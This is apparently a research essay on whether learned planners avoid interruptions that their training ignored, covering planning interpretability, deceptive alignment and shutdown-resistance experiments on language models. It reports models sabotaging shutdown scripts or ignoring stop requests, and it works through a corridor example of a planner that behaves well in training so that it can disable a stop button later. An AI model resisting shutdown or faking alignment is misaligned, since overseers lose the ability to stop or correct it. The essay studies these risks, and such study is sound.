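Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret condition, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals. They also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes needs no world model. Even if it acts optimally, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

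*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot observe the full state. The extension requires δ to be below ½, because otherwise an agent that splits its bets evenly can meet the condition without revealing anything. Its error bounds are looser, allowing an error of up to 12 percentage points for 50 attempts with the same P and δ.

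Under partial observability, the goals in the proof still refer to the environment's true state, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not always need to know the underlying environment. The optimal agent in the proof also has unlimited time, so it can move at random after its first bet. The result might not hold if slow progress carried a penalty.

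### Must the encoded model include interruptions?

These theorems do not distinguish between chosen and executed actions, so we have to infer how they apply to interruptions. This seems to depend on the conditions under which the agent performs well. Suppose the robot in the corridor can try to pass the overseer as often as it likes, and the overseer releases it after each interruption. If the goals count chosen actions and the robot does well at them while the overseer is on duty, its policy must encode that "forward" works about half the time. If the robot instead does well at the uninterrupted task, as a Q-learning agent eventually should, its choices imply that "forward" always works, and the theorem gives no reason to expect its model to include the interruption.

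A robot that performs well on many goals involving people must encode much of what people do. If it can reliably meet an overseer before the overseer reaches the button, its policy contains information about when the overseer will get there. If an interruption cuts the power, a sufficiently general agent has to learn that transition as it would any other. The agent can learn both of these things without predicting that somebody will replace its chosen action.

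Rare interruptions may be missing from the learned model. If the overseer stops 1% of attempts, the error bound at a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 1.5 percentage points, so an agent could satisfy the regret condition while its choices implied that interruptions never happen. The theorem does not cover permanent shutdown, because no action leads from it back to the other states. It also requires fixed transition probabilities, which excludes a button that becomes more reliable during training if the button's effects count as part of the environment. A robot trained for a single task does not have to meet the regret condition.

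Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem establishes that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

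## Do networks learn to plan without being built to, and towards what goal?

To find out whether networks use what they have learned about the world to plan ahead, researchers have trained them on tasks that reward foresight and then looked for plans. Most of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

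### Behavioural signs of planning

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a network made of standard components could learn to plan without a built-in model or search. The main network has three layers with a memory laid out like the board, and runs all three layers three times before each move. It learned from rewards alone, on levels with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, while ATreeC, which has a built-in tree search, solved 57%.

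The researchers defined planning by its effects on behaviour: a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data, and do better with more time to compute. With seven boxes instead of four, the network's performance dropped by only 3.5%. When it trained on just 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller network. To test whether extra time helped, the researchers made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Its memory kept updating during the pause, and it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

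These pauses replaced the network's chosen actions with imposed ones, so they technically fit the definition of an interruption. But they came only after training and they helped the network, so it had nothing to avoid. Orseau, who had co-written the 2016 proof, also co-wrote the paper.

A network could also get results like these without planning, by using many rules of thumb, some of which take several steps to apply. Telling the two apart requires looking inside the network.

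### Reading and changing the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans inside an agent's network using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. For each square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to solve a puzzle by itself, and similar probes given only the board did far worse.

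The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they often change when the first route turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the predictions became more accurate with each round of computation.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues edited the activations in 200 hand-made levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and in another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the shorter route. The edits marked that route as one the agent would never use and directed the agent towards the longer one. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the longer route and solved the level in 90%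 to 99% of cases, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. For box routes, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

Bush and colleagues also compared copies of the network saved early in training and found that those with more readable plans gained more from extra thinking time. They found similar evidence in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

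*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a stricter test on difficult standard levels. A probe of the network's activations predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. Edits to the agent's own movements worked in only 7% and 21% of cases by the same two measures, which suggests that this network plans mainly in terms of boxes.

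They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. It seems to do this to gain computing time before a push that it cannot undo. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves faster during them than at comparable moments. Forcing the agent to pause six times at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of the circling steps with waiting.

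Pacing loses a little reward immediately and gains more later, like the detour past the switch in the corridor example. Training produced pacing without any specific reward for it.

### Has someone found a mesa-optimizer?

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to study how the network builds its plan. Its memory has 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the numbers directly represent future movements. For instance, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box and agent movement changed the agent's next action in 88% of cases, a better result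 than with the probes.

The plan starts with activations next to boxes and targets. Small patterns of weights then copy each activation to the neighbouring square in the direction of movement. These weights encode where a push takes a box, so the network has learned part of a transition model, even though the training rule didn't require it to predict anything about the next state. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a blocked route and erase it. If there are two possible routes for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

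Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a Q-function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network acts on the highest. But a real Q-function for this task would fall with each extra step, since each step subtracts 0.1 points, whereas the activations do not reflect the length of a route. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to the target first, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make the network take the longer one.

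Based on this evidence, they claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had tentatively concluded that the same network did not search, because they found no value attached to each plan. The competing routes and the signal that ranks them are a reason to revise that conclusion.

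Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches according to an objective it represents explicitly. Whether this network fits that definition is debatable, because the same weights hold its preference for targets and build its routes, and its preference for short routes is a by-product of timing. But the network does compare possible futures before it acts, which makes it a learned planner in the sense that matters for interruptions.

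All these Sokoban networks were trained with actor-critic methods, mostly IMPALA. They show that a training rule with no built-in planner can produce a network that plans, but the 2016 proof does not cover actor-critic training. None of the three studies that looked inside the network trained it with one-step Q-learning, although nothing in their results suggests that Q-learning could not produce a similar planner.

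### Planning ahead in language models

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in existing text, which does not obviously require a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for plans that a model never writes down. They say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning).

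In one test, Hanna and Ameisen had models complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", and a model can reliably choose "an" over "a" only if it has already selected the noun. Among five Qwen-3 models, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen then found internal features that represented the planned noun. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely, even in mid-sized models that often got it wrong. Amplifying random features did not have this effect.

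Plans for a whole line of verse were much harder to find. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is forward planning, but the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words had. The models had information about the rhyme from the start but rarely used it to choose the words that came before.

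Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, obtained a similar result with 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. To find out whether the models used it, Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Only one model changed its rhyme often:

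| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's activations | New rhyme after replacing the line break's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The other models kept using the last word of the first line. In Gemma, five attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, accounted for most of the transfer to the line break. The percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma and the rest is too large to be due to chance. A bigger model from another family did not do the same, so size alone does not explain the difference.

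These are fairly small models and short plans. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had found stronger evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, which represented a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on models to plan than next-token prediction does. In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies the correct earlier words, so a model that prepares poorly for a later word does not have to continue from its own mistakes.

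### Learning with frozen weights

A network with memory can also learn after its weights have stopped changing, because what it remembers affects what it does next. Training such a network on many different tasks can turn its weights into a procedure for learning new tasks.

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed how sophisticated this inner learning can be. In each episode, a recurrent network faced a new system of five variables, one of them hidden, that could raise or lower one another. It had four steps to gather evidence. On the fifth, the environment forced one variable to −5, and the network had to pick the variable that would now be highest. Its reward was the value of its pick. On average, random choices earn −1.25 and avoiding the forced variable earns 0. To do better, the network has to work out how forcing that variable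 affects the others.

The researchers trained the network with an actor-critic method, froze its weights and tested it on 408 systems with structures it had never encountered. One version could choose what to observe but could not set any variables, yet it scored higher than the best possible strategy based on correlations. Its advantage came from cases in which a variable with causes of its own was forced to a value from outside. A low value is normally evidence about a variable's causes, but a forced value is not, and the network had learned to treat the two cases differently. Another version, which could set variables, also coped with hidden common causes.

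This result is behavioural, and the paper's "interventions" are changes to variables, with no overseer involved. But a network that can distinguish an imposed value from an ordinary one might also learn to distinguish an imposed stop from one it chose.

Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the inner learning algorithm can have very different properties from the outer one. To see why this matters, suppose designers train the corridor robot in many buildings and let it remember 100 trips in each. Half of the buildings have an overseer who stops every trip on the direct route, and the other half have none. A robot that always takes the direct route averages 12 points per trip, and one that always takes the detour gets 42. But a robot that tries the direct route once, and switches to the detour only if somebody stops it, averages

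½ × 44 + ½ × (−20 + 99 × 42) / 100 ≈ 42.7

An outer update that scores whole trips as they happened favours this third strategy. Trained this way, the robot would start disabling the stop button in a new building after a single interruption, without any change to its weights. If one-step Q-learning were used instead and converged, the robot would stay on the direct route regardless of what it remembered.

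### Training objective and learned objective

A learned planner's goal determines how it uses a forecast of interruptions. Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem of getting this goal right into outer alignment, which means that the training objective captures what the designers want, and inner alignment, which means that the learned objective matches the training objective. In their example of an inner alignment failure, a cleaning robot learns the objective of having as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner, so it cleans well only until it finds a way to make more dust.

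*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates such a mismatch in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal. The agent failed less often when the coin's position varied in a small share of the training levels.

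The reward function was correct throughout. However, the experiment does not show that the agent was planning, since a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour. The path-channels paper comes closer to showing a mismatch inside a planner, but that mismatch concerns only the penalty for extra steps.

### When is an interruption a loss?

None of these planning studies, in Sokoban or in language models, included an overseer whose interruptions the network could foresee or prevent. They therefore provide no evidence about how a learned planner treats interruptions, but we can calculate what different objectives would imply. Suppose the corridor robot is carrying a box, and its planner correctly predicts a 50% risk of being stopped on the 6-step direct route and none on the 8-step detour:

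| Learned objective | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the box on this trip | 0.5 | 1 | Detour |
| The same, but each step of delay reduces the value by 30% | 0.059 | 0.058 | Direct route |
| Have the box delivered by anyone, if a person always finishes interrupted trips | 1 | 1 | No preference |
| Cover as much ground as possible in the next 3 steps | 3 | 3 | No preference |

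The second row shows the effect of impatience. If each step multiplies the value of a delivery by γ, the detour is better only when γ² is greater than ½, so γ must exceed about 0.71, or about 0.995 if the risk of interruption is 1%. In the last row, the planner's horizon ends just before the overseer acts, so the planner loses nothing from the interruption.

The third row depends on what the objective refers to. If it counts only boxes the robot delivers itself, the robot loses something when a person takes over, but it may lose nothing if the objective counts boxes delivered by anyone. It may also lose nothing if it has already achieved all it can. For example, a robot whose objective is to deliver one box a day has no reason to resist being switched off in the afternoon if it has already delivered that day's box.

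An objective that covers many trips can make a robot either more or less likely to disable the button. Suppose the button resets after each trip, so disabling it gains half a delivery. But there is a 2% chance that people will notice and scrap the robot, which would otherwise have made 100 more trips and completed half of them. The expected loss is 0.02 × 50 = 1 delivery, which is more than the gain, so the robot leaves the button alone. A planner that cared only about the current trip would disable it. The longer horizon makes the robot more cooperative here, but only while it thinks people are likely enough to notice.

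A robot can remember past trips without having an objective that covers future ones. For example, it can use its memory of yesterday's interruptions only to complete today's delivery. A robot whose objective covers the next thousand trips may also start each trip with an empty memory, and then any prediction of what the overseer will do has to come from its weights.

### The argument for deceptive alignment

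A planner with a long horizon might also tolerate interruptions if its objective differs from the training objective. It would behave as the training objective requires so that the outer update leaves its own objective intact. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it. The planner must care about what happens after future updates to its weights, understand that it is in training and what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point, for example when it is deployed.

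In the corridor, suppose the planner's goal is to maximise deliveries over 1,000 more training trips and the 100,000 trips that follow. If it disables the button now, the outer update corrects it and it takes the direct route from then on, making at most 1,000 deliveries in training and about 50,000 afterwards. If it takes the direct route during training and disables the button afterwards, it makes 500 deliveries in training and 100,000 afterwards. The second plan yields about twice as many deliveries, and until training ends the planner behaves exactly as a policy that follows Q* would.

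The convergence theorem offers little protection against this, because the outer update can never run after training has ended. If the planner can recognise that training has ended, its behaviour during training need not reveal what it will do afterwards. The main question is whether training would produce a planner that meets the conditions.

One reply is that reinforcement learning usually scores one episode at a time, so it does not directly favor an objective that extends beyond the episode. It may even select against one, because a planner that gives up reward now for later episodes gets a lower score. This reply is weaker if the planner gives up nothing in training, as in the corridor. Designers may also want systems that pursue long projects, and an objective learned on long tasks might not stop at the end of an episode.

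It also matters what the planner learns first. If training gives it the right objective before it knows anything about training, it has no conflicting objective to protect. This seems plausible for a network that starts from random weights and learns only Sokoban. It is less reassuring for language models, because they can learn how developers train them from pretraining text, before reinforcement learning begins.

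Good behaviour might also fail to protect the objective, because the outer update changes weights even when the planner performs well. If so, the planner gains much less from behaving well. Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines this reply and others in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems would behave well in training as a way to gain power later. He put the probability at about 25%, assuming developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to do so. That is a personal estimate, and he made it before researchers had found detailed evidence of a learned planner in any agent.

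No one has shown that the Sokoban network meets any of the three conditions. Its known plans concern boxes and squares within a single level, and the researchers who studied its internals found no representation of training, later levels or anyone who might change its weights.

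## Has a trained agent avoided interruptions that its training ignored?

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would train an agent with a rule that ignores interruptions, confirm that the agent can plan or learn internally, and then check whether it avoids interruptions. Researchers have done each step, but not all three with the same agent.

The Rainbow agent in *AI Safety Gridworlds* did not interfere with the off switch, but researchers tested it in the maze where it had trained and did not check whether it planned internally. The Sokoban networks do plan, but they trained without an overseer. In *Parenting* (2019), researchers checked whether a trained agent would press a button that removes interruptions, but that agent had learned from human guidance.

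Among recent studies, the one by Conrad and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. They trained drones with memory and left takeover steps out of part of the training update. In some later tests, a supervisor took over when another aircraft came within 2 metres, so a drone could have reduced these takeovers by keeping its distance. But the researchers measured how many missions failed because of a takeover, not whether the drones changed course to keep control.

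An older experiment did include a way to disable the button. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, used a small grid in which a simulated person walks around and sometimes presses a red button. The agent earns 10 points for each step in a blue cell and loses 1 point for each step elsewhere. While someone is pressing the button, remote control moves the agent away from the blue cell. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning over 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each:

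| When the person pressed the button | Did the agent disable it? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 9,967 |
| Only after training | No | 5,655 |
| During training | Yes | 9,945 |

The last row seems to contradict the convergence theorem, under which Q-learning should ignore interruptions. The update probably treated the remote control as part of the environment, so staying in the blue cell sometimes appeared to move the agent out of it. If the update had attributed the results of the imposed moves to those moves instead of to staying, staying would have kept its full value.

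The agent in the middle row was never interrupted in training, and it accepted the loss when interruptions began. This is weak evidence about planners, because a planner might predict an interruption it has never experienced.

### Incentives that training hides

The closest controlled evidence comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which doesn't involve interruptions. It studies learners that can improve their future results by changing the data they will receive. For example, a news recommender meant to predict what its users will click can score better by making better predictions or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

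They say an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner that would learn the behaviour at more than chance levels, given enough capacity and training, and hidden from one that would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour. In the corridor from earlier sections, the incentive to disable the stop button is present, because doing so raises the robot's actual return, but it is hidden from a one-step Q-learner.

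A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it lacks capacity or training, or by chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" simple enough that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the intended answer is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly 0 on the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. Always predicting just over 0.5 for one raises its error to about 1.25 but removes the other's error, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it makes a worse prediction now to get an easier problem later.

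The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own past self. The reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more on the current step and lowers the reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the learner is meant to consider only the immediate reward and defect. Cooperating counts as a failure because it shows that the learner is giving up immediate reward for a later benefit, as the robot does when it takes the detour past the switch.

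### Adding a second optimiser

Simple learners passed both tests and almost never pursued the hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many copies of a learner in parallel. At regular intervals, PBT replaces the lowest-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the highest-scoring 20%, including their weights, and randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate. The reward function and each learner's own update stayed the same.

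With PBT, learners often failed both tests, particularly when the population was large and the intervals were short. Larger populations are more likely to contain a learner that happens to invest in the future, and shorter intervals give PBT more chances to copy it.

Part of the reason is that PBT can compare learners over a longer period than their own updates cover. Learners in the prisoner's dilemma also cooperated when the researchers replaced PBT with another outer optimiser that added up rewards over several steps, but not when it counted only one step. PBT, however, caused cooperation even when it selected after every step. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and is now being rewarded for it. A steady cooperator scores 0 on each step and a steady defector scores −½, so PBT copies the cooperator.

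Q-learning could fail for a similar reason without PBT. In 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of 0, the agent cooperated most of the time, and it continued to do so in longer runs of 50,000 steps. Defecting would have an average value of 0 and cooperating −½ if the agent's previous action were equally likely to be either one, but the agent usually repeats its last action. When defecting starts to look better, the agent switches to it and earns ½ once, then −½ for each further defection, which lowers its estimate of the value of defecting.

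This happened only when the researchers engineered the starting point. They gave the agent an artificial memory of a defection that had earned −½, and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without this kind of start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The failures don't contradict the convergence theorem, because the reward depended on the agent's previous action, which the agent could not observe. A robot facing two doors that look identical has the same problem.

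### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy they call context swapping. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that invests in one copy soon moves on, and the next learner there gets the benefit. Investing therefore gives a learner no advantage under PBT. A robot that disabled a stop button in its corridor would leave the safer corridor to a competitor.

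In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without PBT. But with 10 learners and selection after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

The researchers then built a toy news recommender, a small network that predicts which article a user will choose. Showing a user an article makes that type of user more interested in its topic, and users come back more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. Over 20 trials, recommenders trained with PBT became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. They caused more change than equally accurate recommenders trained without PBT, but only above 60% accuracy.

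Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the environment become different over time, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. In the unit tests, all the copies kept the same rules and the same best behaviour.

Suppose designers train 20 corridor robots with one-step Q-learning and regularly replace the four that earn the lowest actual returns with copies of the four that earn the highest. If an error sends a few robots along the detour, they average 42 while the others average 12, so the designers copy them. Q-learning would keep pushing the copies back towards the direct route, and the outcome would depend on which process worked faster. Designers would be making the same selection by hand if they chose between saved versions of a network by the returns each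 earned with an overseer on duty.

However, the designers put PBT outside the original learner, and it scores the learners on rewards they actually received. A learned planner is inside the network, and in the direct test only the outer update would have shaped its choices. The study therefore supports the worry about learned planners only by analogy. It shows that an incentive hidden from one update can still shape a system that includes another optimiser, but it doesn't show that training would produce such an optimiser inside the network.

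### Shutdown tests on language models

Experiments on shutdown resistance in language models are much more common. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. The models worked on a series of simple problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would run a shutdown script. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task.

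The rates differed greatly between models and depended on the wording of the prompt. In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow shutdown and in 7 of 100 when it was, according to Chin's review of such experiments, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

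A newer set of tests, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), covers more realistic work. It took recorded sessions of coding agents at work, cut each one off at a random point, and inserted a request to stop. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the trusted operator. Six versions of the request gave different circumstances, such as a cancelled task or an emergency elsewhere.

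The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sets: SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' recorded conversations with coding agents). They tried six requests at ten positions in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

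They had also run a smaller version on two of the sets, in which the request arrived as plain text with no trusted operator and no way to check the signature. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not comply:

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, unverifiable | Terminal-Bench, unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 |
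| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 23.0 |

Most models ignored requests more often when the requests were unverifiable, and in 77% of the non-compliant responses to these requests, the model simply carried on with the task. But apart from the difference in signature, the verifiable version also listed "stop" as an available action and added a reminder to each request, which may have made stopping more likely.

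Whether models stopped also depended on the circumstances described in the request. They almost always stopped when told that the task had been cancelled. On SWE-bench, they complied least often when told that they had used 95% of their budget. In one such case, Kimi K3 replied: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

### Requests and overrides

None of these results tests the off-policy guarantee. Nobody has shown that the developers trained these models with a rule that ignores interruptions, and published recipes for training language models mostly use policy-gradient methods, which the theorem does not cover.

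A request also differs from an interruption because the agent can ignore a request. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the governance of AI agents, points out that a model treats even a firm instruction as one consideration among others. Whether the system halts depends on the program that carries out the model's output, and on who controls that program's permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop.

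The guarantee doesn't even imply that an agent will obey requests to stop. Suppose the overseer in the corridor only asks the robot to stop, and the robot is free to ignore the request. From that point, carrying on is worth 47 points and standing still until the episode ends is worth −17. If the reward function has no penalty for ignoring the overseer, the theorem implies that a Q-learning agent that has converged perfectly will ignore the request every time.

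Sabotaging a shutdown script is closer to disabling the stop button, because the script would have stopped the model. But the script was part of the environment the model was working in, like the power cut in an earlier section. An agent trained by ordinary Q-learning could also learn to prevent such a shutdown.

A planner must anticipate interruptions to avoid them. Biyani and colleagues insert the request into a recorded session, so the model has no chance to prevent it beforehand. They acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. The shutdown-script experiments are better evidence about anticipation because the models received a warning, but not about the effect of an update that ignores interruptions.

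### Explanations other than planning

A model may ignore a request because it doubts where the request came from. In 39% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious, and most of these responses came from Qwen. This caution can be useful. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the models had to read, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok in 15, while Qwen never stopped.

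However, doubt about authority does not explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was genuine, compared with 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench.

Another model sorted the stated reasons into categories, with these results as percentages of the non-compliant responses:

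| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The task is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 1.8 | 0 | 18.5 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

The remaining responses gave other reasons or treated the request as a deadline. Almost a fifth of the cases on SWE-chat look like a wrong choice of command rather than resistance. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a stated reason may not be what caused the response.

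A model may also misunderstand which instruction has priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the shutdown-script test and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority. But according to Chin, Grok 4 still interfered with the shutdown about 90% of the time under a strongly worded instruction.

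A model that misunderstands its priorities may still be planning. If it treats the task as its goal and predicts that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, it can disable the shutdown for the same reason the corridor robot takes the detour. But a model might also have learned a general habit of getting around obstacles. Chin reports that Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown-script test, suggested that training on mathematics and coding could encourage this habit, because it rewards correct final answers even when the model ignores some instructions. Such a habit would not require the model to foresee the shutdown or compare possible futures.

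Models may also learn to avoid interruptions from text written by people. Researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes act to keep other models running. They suggested that the models could be reproducing patterns in human data, such as people protecting those they care about (Fortune, 2026). A model that copied such a pattern could resist a shutdown even when that didn't help its task.

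Fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated data can have a similar effect. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated searches to find 6,575 small datasets that resemble ordinary training data but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. A typical dataset had about 150 examples. Machine-learning researchers who read datasets predicted the side effect correctly 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The fine-tuning used example answers, with no rewards or interruptions. So a model's resistance to shutdown is not evidence that it learned to avoid interruptions during reinforcement learning.

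These explanations make different predictions. A planner should stop interfering with the shutdown mechanism if interference no longer works, or if the shutdown no longer affects its goal, whereas an agent acting out of habit could continue. This is hard to test with a commercial language model because outsiders do not know how its developers trained it. Researchers would get a clearer answer by training an agent themselves.

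### The missing experiment

A direct test could use a set of mazes modelled on the corridor, each with an overseer on the direct route and a switch on a longer one. Researchers would train networks with one-step Q-learning, following the conditions of the proof as closely as possible. The stop would replace the robot's action without cutting its power, the update would credit the action the robot executed, and the overseer would always let some trips through.

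Some networks would have a memory and others would not. The mazes would also need puzzles like those in Sokoban, so that learning to plan would improve the networks' performance. Before testing for avoidance, the researchers would check for planning with the probes and edits described in the previous section. It is uncertain whether Q-learning would produce the same kind of planner.

Two comparison groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would train without interruptions, to show how often a robot uses the switch by accident. The other would train on the returns it received, interruptions included, and should learn to disable the button. If it did not, the mazes would be too difficult, and a lack of avoidance in the main group would not mean much.

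After training, the researchers would freeze the weights and move the robots to unfamiliar mazes. Some mazes would have a cable instead of a switch, and others a switch that did nothing. The researchers would run each maze twice from the same starting conditions, once with the overseer visible and once without. Conrad and colleagues used this method to isolate the effects of takeovers. A robot that took the longer route only when the overseer was visible and the switch worked would probably be using a prediction of the interruption.

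A longer detour would help distinguish such a prediction from small errors in the Q-values. Under Q*, a 14-step detour would be worth 8 points less than the direct route, instead of 2. A planner that expected an interruption half the time would still prefer the detour, valuing it at 36 and the direct route at 12.

A test for learning with frozen weights would send each robot through the same new maze several times. If a robot with memory started using the switch after its first interruption and a robot without memory did not, the avoidance would depend on what the robot with memory remembered. Clearing its memory between trips should then stop the avoidance.

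The researchers would also train probes to predict an interruption from the network's activations before the overseer acted. They would test the probes on new mazes and compare them with probes that received only the robot's current view.

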